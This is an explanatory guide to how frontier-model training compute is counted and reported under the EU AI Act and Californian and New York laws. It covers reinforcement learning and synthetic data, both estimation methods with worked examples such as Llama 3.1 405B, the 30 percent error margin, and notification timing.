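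California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's amended law uses almost the same wording, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out.

The words "computing for" reinforcement learning probably cover the model's practice attempts, since reinforcement learning cannot happen without them. It is less clear whether the total includes computation used to generate synthetic data. Generating data is neither a training run nor a modification to a model, and legislators could have named it, as the EU did. But under the statute the total "shall include" the listed stages, and this wording does not necessarily exclude others. The narrower reading, which leaves out synthetic data, seems more natural, but a developer close to 10^26 operations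 should get legal advice before relying on it.

New York's original law also covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, regardless of the distilled model's own compute. According to Cooley, the amendment removed this clause. The removal suggests that the compute used to train the frontier model does not bring the distilled model under the law. It does not settle whether the compute that the frontier model used to generate training data counts towards the distilled model's total.

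### Why reinforcement learning and synthetic data are difficult

Erben and colleagues test their first rule on two systems. One is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible future positions, and the search results became training examples. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11 FLOP.

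AlphaGo Zero's search used about 540 times as much compute as its parameter updates, so a rule that counted only the updates would miss more than 99.8 percent of the total. The researchers include the search because it depended on the model's skill at the time, and the positions it produced would be much less useful for training a different model. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language models also learn from their own attempts.

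The second system is Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage of its post-training, AllenAI used direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to prefer better answers:

1. Several outside models, and the model itself, answered a set of prompts.
2. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers formed pairs of better and worse ones.
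3. A fixed copy of the model calculated how likely it was to give each answer.
4. The developers trained the model to favor the better answers, using the fixed copy's probabilities for comparison.

Under the study's rule, the last two steps count. The fixed copy's probabilities are useful only for training this model. Producing the prompts, answers and grades does not count, because developers could reuse them to train other models.

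The included steps used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model. This estimate is based on 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, with about six operations per parameter per token for training and about two for running the fixed copy. The model's average score on a set of tests was 61.2 after this stage, compared with 58.2 after fine-tuning alone.

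The two cases are not entirely consistent, because the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's positions counts, while the compute used to generate Tülu's own answers does not. The study explicitly includes reinforcement learning in which a model's outputs determine its next training data, so a language model's attempts count if the developer alternates between generating them and updating the model. If the developer instead generates all the attempts first and trains on them later, they look more like Tülu's reusable answers, even though the amount of compute might be almost the same.

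The researchers give three reasons for excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. An auditor often cannot tell whether text is synthetic or which model generated it. A developer that generates its own data should not have a higher total than one that buys equivalent data. The compute needed for each useful sample also varies widely, because developers discard different proportions of what they generate.

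The last objection is weaker under the Commission's rule, because a provider that counts every sample only needs to know how much its model generated, not how much of that it kept. The Commission treats purchased private data the same as data generated in-house, although the buyer may struggle to find out how much compute the seller used. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, so an EU provider cannot safely leave it out just because another method would be easier.

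Even the Commission's total omits the compute used to train a separate teacher model, although the quality of the student model's training data depends on it. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 paper by the research organization Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, criticizes compute rules for this reason. It cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3 percent of its teacher's training compute.

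### One model with four totals

A hypothetical model illustrates the effect of these choices. A developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on 2 trillion of them. The developer also used a 200-billion-parameter teacher model to generate 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data. It kept 1 trillion, which are included in the 12 trillion pre-training tokens, and discarded the rest.

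Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two:

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 12 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Training on reinforcement learning attempts | 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating reinforcement learning attempts | 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^23 |
| Generating the synthetic data that the developer kept | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 4 × 10^23 |
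| Generating the synthetic data that it discarded | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 4 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Adding these components one at a time gives four totals:

| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | Where this total applies |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 8.4 × 10^24 | The EU definition for ordinary models, read narrowly |
| Updates and all reinforcement learning attempts | 9.2 × 10^24 | The first rule in Erben and colleagues; probably SB 53 |
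| The above and the synthetic data it kept | 9.6 × 10^24 | None of these rules, but an easy result to reach from the final dataset |
| The above and the synthetic data it discarded | 1.12 × 10^25 | The EU cumulative total |

Only the EU cumulative total is above 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission. The developer would overlook this duty if it kept good records of the final dataset but none of the discarded data. The discarded tokens account for about one-seventh of the total, even though the model was never trained on them.

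Generating the reinforcement learning attempts makes up about 9 percent of the 9.2 × 10^24 total. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of a component this small, but it exceeds the Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent allowance for small components. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, but this margin is for imprecise calculations and does not let a provider deliberately leave out computation that counts.

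Small changes to the example would remove the duty to notify. The total would be 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the synthetic data were public, or if the developer had rejected all of it and used other text instead. The total would also stay below the 10^25 threshold if the teacher had fewer than 80 billion active parameters, because generating 5 trillion tokens would then use less than the remaining 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

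The total in this example still omits some computation. A 20-billion-parameter reward model that read all 4 trillion tokens of attempts would use about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher's forward passes over the prompts also helped generate the synthetic data, and they would add about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the prompts contained 1 trillion tokens. These additions would not change the result here, but they could push a model with a total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold.

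The same problem would arise in California for a model ten times as large. Its totals would range from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.12 × 10^26 operations, so whether SB 53 covered it could depend on how synthetic data is treated, which is unsettled.

### How much compute is in dispute

These differences mattered less when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of its pre-training compute. They guessed the amount of data in each training step because Meta had not published it.

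Reinforcement learning has since increased post-training's share of compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about one-fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training the underlying model. This is about 17 percent of the two combined. Erben and colleagues say that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute budget for the related R1 model, but they cite an Epoch AI analysis, so the two figures are not independent.

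Generating synthetic data can add just as much compute. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text that other models had generated. Epoch AI, which describes phi-4 as an extreme case, estimates that generating this text took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training. In the hypothetical model, synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning as a whole each take 28 percent as much compute as pre-training. Both figures are slightly above the published examples, so the model is plausible but not typical of what was known in 2025.

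The shares may now be much larger. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through problems in steps, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that used 10 percent as much compute as pre-training would catch up in about three and a half to seven months. That growth cannot last long once reasoning training takes up much of a developer's budget, but Epoch AI expected that reasoning training could soon account for most of the training compute in frontier models. Most developers do not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this has happened.

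A small share of compute can also have a large effect on capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably based on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77 percent. The additional training probably used less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also spent more time on each answer. This weighs against the 20 percent allowance, because a developer would not have had to track the training that made the biggest difference. Erben and colleagues partly address this by letting the regulator request details of any technique, but the regulator would first have to know that the technique mattered.

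Outside estimates may also be lower than a provider's EU total even when that total is correct. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training compute but leave out synthetic data generation. For the hypothetical model, an outsider using this method would get less than 10^25 FLOP even with perfect information.

### The records each total requires

A developer's accounts usually follow its teams, machines and suppliers, so the parts of one model's total may be in several places:

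| Component | Records the developer needs | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Training job logs, token counts, and a history linking each job to the final checkpoint | Jobs that a team restarted or ran on another cluster |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | Logs from the machines that generated the attempts, including tokens not used for training | Generation that the company recorded as ordinary model use |
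| Synthetic data generated in-house | The teacher's active parameters, and counts of prompt, kept and discarded tokens | Work that the company charged to a data team or an earlier project |
| Synthetic data from an outside service | API bills, token counts, and the supplier's information about its model | The size of the supplier's model |
| Merged or reused parameters | The source and training compute of every component | Training by a previous team or another company |
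| Exclusions | Job labels and a written reason for each exclusion | Test outputs that someone later used for training |

To calculate the 8.4 × 10^24 total in the example, the developer needs only the training logs. For the 9.2 × 10^24 total, it also needs logs from the machines that generated the reinforcement learning attempts. Those machines may be separate from the training machines, and someone could leave out their logs because they have a label such as "inference". The EU cumulative total requires records from the team that prepared the data, which may have finished its work months before training began.

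If the discarded samples have been deleted, the developer can still use the acceptance rate to estimate how many tokens the teacher model generated. For example, if the final dataset has 1 trillion tokens and the acceptance rate was 20 percent, the teacher generated 5 trillion. If the developer kept neither the samples nor the rate, it has no reliable way to reconstruct the figure. It should therefore save the token counts when it generates the data, even if it doesn't keep the text.

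A provider that kept only the documents Erben and colleagues recommend could calculate their study's total but not the Commission's. Those documents cover the machines used in each training phase, how efficiently the machines ran, how long training took, the model's architecture and the estimation method. They don't cover discarded data, because the study excludes synthetic data generation from its total.

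Hardware records alone have a similar weakness. They show how much work a group of chips did but, as Erben and colleagues point out, not how much of it went to each technique. They also don't cover a closed model that the developer uses through another company's API. The API bill may show that the developer bought 5 trillion tokens, but not whether the model has 50 billion active parameters or 200 billion. In the hypothetical example, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP with 50 billion active parameters and 1.12 × 10^25 with 200 billion. The developer should ask the supplier for the figure, preferably in the contract, and record a range if the supplier refuses.

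A developer that reuses data can undercount its compute if it relies on cost centers. Accountants charge a dataset to one project, usually the first to use it, to avoid counting the same expense several times. The EU total for each model trained on a private dataset, however, includes the compute used to generate that dataset. If the developer in the example had already used its 5 trillion tokens for an earlier model, the new model's accounts might show no cost for them, but its cumulative total would still include the full 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

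## Calculating training compute and stating the error

Training software does not usually count the operations it performs, so a developer has to estimate the total. The two standard methods are the architecture-based method, which starts from the size of the model and the amount of data, and the hardware-based method, which starts from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, if in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

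### The architecture-based method

For most large language models, the calculation takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all the computation. For each token in the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a number that represents part of the input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, uses the same factor of two for every parameter matrix in its operation count for Llama 3.

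The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter because the software does two calculations, each the same size as the forward pass. One finds how the model's error depends on each layer's inputs, which the software needs to continue back to earlier layers. The other finds how the error depends on each parameter, which it needs to update the parameters.

"Training tokens" means tokens processed, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. The formula gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset instead would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 164 times too low.

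### Where the formula fails

The formula overstates the compute of a mixture-of-experts model if the developer uses the total number of parameters instead of the number active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the model Trinity Large as having 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with active parameters, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP with total parameters, well above it. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

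Frozen layers are parts of a model that a developer leaves unchanged while training the rest. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the software does not calculate an update for it. Suppose a developer adds 1 billion new parameters to a frozen model with 100 billion and trains on 1 trillion tokens. The total is about 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting only the new parameters would give 6 × 10^21, almost 70 times too low. (If all the frozen layers come before the trainable ones, the software can stop the backward pass early, and each frozen parameter takes only two operations.)

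Long texts cause a different problem. The formula leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the text. Attention takes more work per token as the text gets longer, although the number of parameters stays the same. A standard layer with width d, the number of values that represent each token, has about 12d² parameters and therefore needs about 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. For a text of T tokens, attention adds about 2Td on average, if the count leaves out comparisons with later tokens, which a language model cannot see when it makes a prediction. The ratio is:

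attention work ÷ parameter work ≈ 2Td ÷ 24d² = T ÷ 12d

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 4 percent to its compute for texts of 8,192 tokens and about 67 percent for texts of 131,072 tokens. Meta used the longer texts for only about 5 percent of training, according to Erben and colleagues, so the overall effect was small. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6 percent less. They recommend the simple formula for most training and a detailed one for training that relies mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

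A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives a test for whether attention is small enough to ignore, but the test appears to contain a mistake. Under the test, the number of parameters should be significantly larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, whereas the calculation above compares the model's width with that figure. Any model with a billion parameters would pass the test as written, even with a context of 10 million tokens. A model with a width of 2,048, trained on texts of 131,072 tokens, would also pass, although its attention would take more than five times as much computation as its parameters.

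The formula is also unsuitable for many image models. These models apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of an image, so their compute depends on image size as well as the number of parameters. The Commission uses the hardware-based method for its example of an image model.

### The hardware-based method

The hardware-based formula is:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

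Peak speed is the most operations per second that the chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they often wait for data or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20 to 60 percent for language model training.

Many monitoring tools use the name "GPU utilisation" for a different number, the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip can be busy 95 percent of the time and still reach only 40 percent of its peak speed. A developer that put 95 percent into the formula instead of 40 would calculate more than twice the compute it used.

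The Commission tells providers to calculate each period separately if the number of chips changes. They should also do so if the type of work changes, because generating text usually achieves much lower utilisation than training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 100 days. It trains at 40 percent utilisation for 60 days and generates practice attempts for reinforcement learning at 10 percent for the other 40 days. The total is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Assuming 40 percent utilisation for all 100 days would give 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

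The hardware-based and architecture-based methods are not always independent. In its instructions for a speed test on Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA calculates utilisation by multiplying the number of text sequences processed by the operations needed for each, then dividing by the time taken, the number of chips and their peak speed. If a developer uses this measure for its whole run and puts it into the hardware-based formula, the time, the chips and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture-based estimate. The two results will then agree even if the developer has used the wrong number of active parameters in both.

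### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It is no longer a leading model, but Meta published enough about its training for both calculations. It is a dense model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on it, explains, so every parameter counts. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, gives the number of training tokens as 15.6 trillion. The architecture-based estimate is:

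6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

For the hardware-based estimate, the model card from Meta gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. In its announcement of Llama 3, Meta reported more than 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 16,000 chips, which is about 40 percent of the peak. The estimate is:

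30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16 percent higher than the architecture-based estimate, and both inputs could explain the gap. The 40 percent figure describes Meta's most efficient setup, not an average over the whole run. The paper reports 38 to 43 percent for different setups, which would put the total between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25.

The model card also does not specify whether the 30.84 million hours include interruptions. According to the paper, effective training took up more than 90 percent of one 54-day period. If a tenth of the hours produced no useful training, the estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, within 3 percent of the detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues. The true figure is therefore probably close to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

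Small changes to the inputs can have much larger effects:

| Change to the hardware-based calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None: 30.84 million hours, 989 trillion FLOP/s, 40 percent utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 16,384 chips for 54 days, in place of the reported hours | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 50 percent utilisation | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 39.3 million hours | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 8.8 × 10^25 |
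| 95 percent utilisation, the share of time the chips were busy | 1.04 × 10^26 |

The Commission assumes 50 percent utilisation in its own hardware-based examples. For Llama, using that figure instead of the 40 percent Meta achieved raises the estimate by a quarter. The Commission's example of an image model took 200,000 hours on NVIDIA's older A100 chips. At 50 percent utilisation, the total is about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold for general-purpose models, but at 40 percent it would be 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold. A provider should therefore measure its own utilisation rather than copy the Commission's figure.

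The 39.3 million hours in the table are Meta's total for three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, attributed all the hours to the largest model. A developer could easily make the same mistake with an internal summary that covers a whole model family.

### Mistakes that can double the total

Using the wrong peak speed can easily double the result. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The chip's advertised 16-bit speed is also 1,979 trillion if it uses "sparsity", a feature that skips multiplications by zero when half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. Most developers do not train this way, so the lower figure usually applies. The Next Platform's *Meta’s Llama 3 AI Is Smart* correctly compares Meta's 400 trillion FLOP/s with the speed without sparsity.

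The peak and the utilisation must also refer to the same number format. A speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s is 40 percent of the 16-bit peak but 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. Either percentage gives the right total when used with its own peak, but using 40 percent with the 8-bit peak doubles the total.

Utilisation figures sometimes include recomputed activations, which the EU total excludes. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, it performs eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and a true utilisation of 40 percent appears as 53 percent. Using the inflated figure raises the total by a third at most, but other errors can occur alongside it.

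A developer can also overstate compute by counting hours when the chips were idle or doing something else. The Next Platform describes two Meta clusters with 24,576 chips each, while the largest Llama run used up to 16,384. Multiplying all the chips in one cluster by the length of the run would overstate the total by half, and including both clusters would triple it. Counting reserved time also overstates the total if a developer books a cluster for four months and trains for two.

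When several jobs share a chip, each job's log may record the full hour, so adding the logs counts that hour more than once. Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for each program on a shared chip. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest number format on the chip, which is cautious but may overstate the total. They expect sharing to be rare in the largest training runs. Where it occurs, the architecture-based method avoids the problem because it counts each job's tokens.

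The errors from these mistakes multiply together. Using Meta's total hours for all three models, the 8-bit peak and 50 percent utilisation would give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. That is about three and a half times the likely figure and above the American states' threshold of 10^26.

### Number formats and what counts as an operation

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training can halve the time a run takes, but it does not change the number of operations counted. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule, because precision has little effect on the capability of models trained with the same number of operations.

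However, their treatment of BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with additions, is hard to reconcile with this rule. They estimate that BitNet uses about 38 times less energy than a standard model for the same arithmetic, so they divide the formula's factor of six by 38 to get 0.16. This counts an energy saving as a reduction in operations, even though an addition is still one operation.

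The difference could decide which rules apply. A BitNet model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would total 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the ordinary formula and 4.8 × 10^22 with the lower factor. Only the first total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A developer should count the operations directly, including additions.

### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had published enough information to use both methods. The two estimates in a pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier research in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two. Some of the 23 pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two, since one standard deviation above the average is 2.08.

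The estimates were closely correlated (R² = 0.897), but a strong correlation across models of very different sizes is compatible with errors large enough to misclassify a model near a threshold.

The researchers propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product, as the final figure. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. For Llama, the estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 give about 4.1 × 10^25.

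The choice of average can determine whether a model's estimated compute exceeds a threshold. If two estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, their geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, but the harmonic mean from the study's annex is 9.92 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

Averaging helps when both estimates have modest random errors, but not when one contains a mistake. If one estimate is correct at 8 × 10^24 and the other is twice as high because the developer used the wrong peak speed, their geometric mean is 1.13 × 10^25. The developer should therefore find out why the estimates differ before averaging them. The Commission does not require two estimates or an average.

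Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. But hardware records do not separate the compute that the EU rules include from what they exclude. An EU provider will therefore usually need to calculate the compute for each training stage from the number of tokens and parameters, then use the hardware records to check the total.

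The gap can be much wider for small models. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100 hours to train, which at 50 percent utilisation comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission does not name the model, but the details appear to match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* lists that model with 9 trillion training tokens and calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a twelfth of the Commission's figure and below the 10^23 threshold.

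If the two models are the same, actual utilisation may have been only about 4 percent. Small models can use large chips inefficiently, and the chip-hours may include other work, such as running larger models to guide the training. Either way, a provider of a small model should not rely only on chip-hours and an assumed utilisation.

### Estimates of closed models

Outsiders face much greater uncertainty when a developer publishes neither its model's size nor the amount of training data. According to Erben and colleagues, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, and large training runs usually last two to four months. Assuming the Commission's peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and utilisation between 20 and 60 percent, the training compute could be anywhere from 7.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

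Even if the reported number of chips is correct, the highest figure is six times the lowest, and the range includes the EU threshold. More information about the length of the run or the utilisation would narrow the range considerably. For many newer closed models, outsiders also lack a reliable chip count, and a published estimate without a range can easily look more certain than it is.

### The EU's 30 percent margin

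The Commission allows an overall error of 30 percent "of the reported estimate". If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true amount could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The upper end is above the threshold for systemic risk, although the reported figure is below it.

If the true amount may be up to 30 percent above or below the estimate, the range includes the 10^25 FLOP threshold for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP. With a lower estimate, the true amount is under the threshold, and with a higher one it is over.

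The guidelines do not specify what a provider should do when the estimated range includes the threshold. Since the Commission asks for the provider's best judgement, the most natural reading is that the provider should compare its central estimate with the threshold. A provider that chose the lowest plausible value for every uncertain input would not be using its best judgement. The definitions in the American state laws do not include an error margin.

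The 30 percent figure is a maximum, and a provider can often show that its own error is smaller. Suppose its total is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 7.5 × 10^24 comes from training that it measured to within 5 percent. The other 1.1 × 10^24 comes from generating purchased synthetic data, and could be wrong by up to 60 percent because the supplier will not disclose the size of its model. If both errors are as large as possible and in the same direction, the total is wrong by about 1.04 × 10^24, or 12 percent. The provider meets the overall margin despite the poor estimate for the purchased data, and its highest plausible total is 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If it had applied the full 30 percent, the upper end would have been 1.12 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

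The margin also covers many ordinary differences between the two methods, but not all. The geometric mean of two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 is within 30 percent of both. For Llama, however, the hardware-based estimate at 50 percent utilisation differs from the simple architecture-based one by 31 percent of the reported figure, which slightly exceeds the margin if the architecture-based estimate is correct.

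Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. For each stage of training, a useful record includes the active parameters, the tokens processed, the length of the texts, the number format, the chip-hours and how the provider measured utilisation. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a Swiss open language model, also includes code for the calculation. It estimates 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for the version with 70 billion parameters, using a detailed count instead of the simple formula. Even if the true total were 30 percent higher, it would be 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU threshold.

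## Filing a notification and contesting the classification

The European Commission tells providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider must keep tracking the compute it has used and expects to use, in case a later change takes the total over the threshold.

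### When the two weeks begin

The legal text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, starts the two-week notification period when a model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will. Under the guidelines, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. The Commission gives no percentage, but a provider whose planned training will probably exceed 10^25 FLOP should not wait for certainty before notifying.

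A provider can easily miss the deadline when it adds training later. Suppose it estimates a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, including planned post-training, and correctly decides not to notify. On 1 March, after pre-training, it approves another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which will start on 1 April and last 50 days. The expected total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must notify by 15 March. The model passes the threshold around 26 April. A provider that waited until then and took the full two weeks would notify on 10 May, eight weeks late.

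Providers make this mistake when they estimate the compute of each training run separately, although the legal total covers the whole model. They can avoid it by recalculating the total whenever someone approves more compute for an existing model. The guidelines do not specify whose knowledge counts within a company, but the legal team's ignorance of the extra training would be a weak excuse if the engineers knew about it.

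The first estimate can also be too low if it covers only pre-training. Pre-training accounted for only 7.2 × 10^24 of the hypothetical model's cumulative 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. The rest went to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which other teams may have planned. A chip reservation can overstate a model's compute, because it shows the most a company could use and several models may share it.

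The European Commission's texts are inconsistent about whether a model below 10^25 FLOP can require a notification. In the plain-language summary it publishes above Article 52, the Commission says that providers must notify if their model meets the compute threshold "or high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. In its guidelines, however, it says that the duty currently applies only when a model passes the compute threshold or when someone makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

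Under the guidelines, a provider whose model used 8 × 10^24 FLOP but matched the leading models would have the systemic-risk duties but would not have to notify anyone. A provider can probably rely on this interpretation, but notifying voluntarily would be safer.

### What the notification contains

A notification must include the information needed to show that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The European Commission asks for two things in particular:

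- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

The provider should compare its estimate with the threshold before rounding. A total of 1.004 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold and requires a notification, although the provider will report it as 1.0 × 10^25. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so two significant figures can suggest more precision than the estimate has.

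A provider can use the description of its method to explain that its records do not match the legal categories. It could give separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, say which of them are forecasts, and list any exclusions that depend on a debatable reading of the guidelines. The Commission doesn't require this breakdown, but without it officials cannot tell whether a figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP includes the compute used to generate data that the provider then discarded.

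According to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission's web page accompanying the guidelines, providers must send notifications through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents. An authorised representative can file for the provider.

### How early a regulator should hear

Early notice gives a regulator more time to prepare, but the provider knows less about the model. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a provider could notify:

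| Point in development | Usual timing | What the provider knows | Main drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute available and an approximate model size | The estimate is very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The architecture, the amount of data and a preliminary plan | The estimate is still quite uncertain |
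| Scaling experiments (small runs that predict how a large one will go) | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested architecture and training settings | The method may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the resources committed | The regulator has little time to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of compute used | The provider has already committed major resources |
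| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The final compute used | It is too late for the regulator to prevent harm |

The researchers recommend that providers notify when they commit resources, at which point they have a reliable estimate but have not yet used most of the compute. By then they can describe the chips assigned to each training phase, the chips' expected utilisation, the estimation method, the shortest and longest likely training times, and the main milestones. These details would let officials check the calculation, which they cannot do from a total and a short description.

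The law may require notification earlier than Erben and colleagues recommend. They look for the point when the provider is reasonably certain, while the Commission's test is whether the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. A provider planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would meet that test well before it had a final configuration, since even a large error in its estimate would leave the total above 10^25.

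For a model closer to the threshold, the two-week limit can defeat the purpose of early notice. If a provider commits its resources three days before training and notifies two weeks later, the Commission learns of the model on the eleventh day of training. The Act also requires notification "without delay", so a provider that has its figures ready should not use the full two weeks.

Resource commitment is also hard to identify if a provider trains a model continuously, with no separate large runs. The study suggests that such a provider should notify when it commits to a training program that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period, but does not specify how long that period should be. If a provider has already used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and plans to use another 2 × 10^24 each year, a one-year period would not require notification, while a three-year period would.

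If notification is due before training, the regulator receives a forecast of training compute. It would learn more from three notices, sent when compute is allocated, after the main training run and when the final model is ready. At allocation, officials could check whether the planned chips and training time are consistent with the forecast, but not whether the provider will keep to its plan. They could also ask the provider to predict the model's test results, as Erben and colleagues mention, to learn a little about how well it can anticipate what the model will do.

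A notice after the main run could replace the planned chip-hours and tokens with measured ones, and officials could compare the two. The provider would still have to estimate total compute, so the study's claim that it is known with "complete certainty" at the end of training is too strong. The notice would also leave out any later reinforcement learning, which could account for much of what the model can do.

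The third notice could include that later training, the full synthetic data total and actual test results. It would come too late to affect training, though possibly before release. Even this total would be provisional, because later updates by the same provider count as part of the same model.

The Commission's rules on notification do not require further notices once a provider has reported a total above the threshold. They also include no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the provider cancels the run. The AI Office can request the model's technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date, but without further notices it may not know when to do so.

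### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute can present arguments with its notification that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", on the basis of the model's specific characteristics. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

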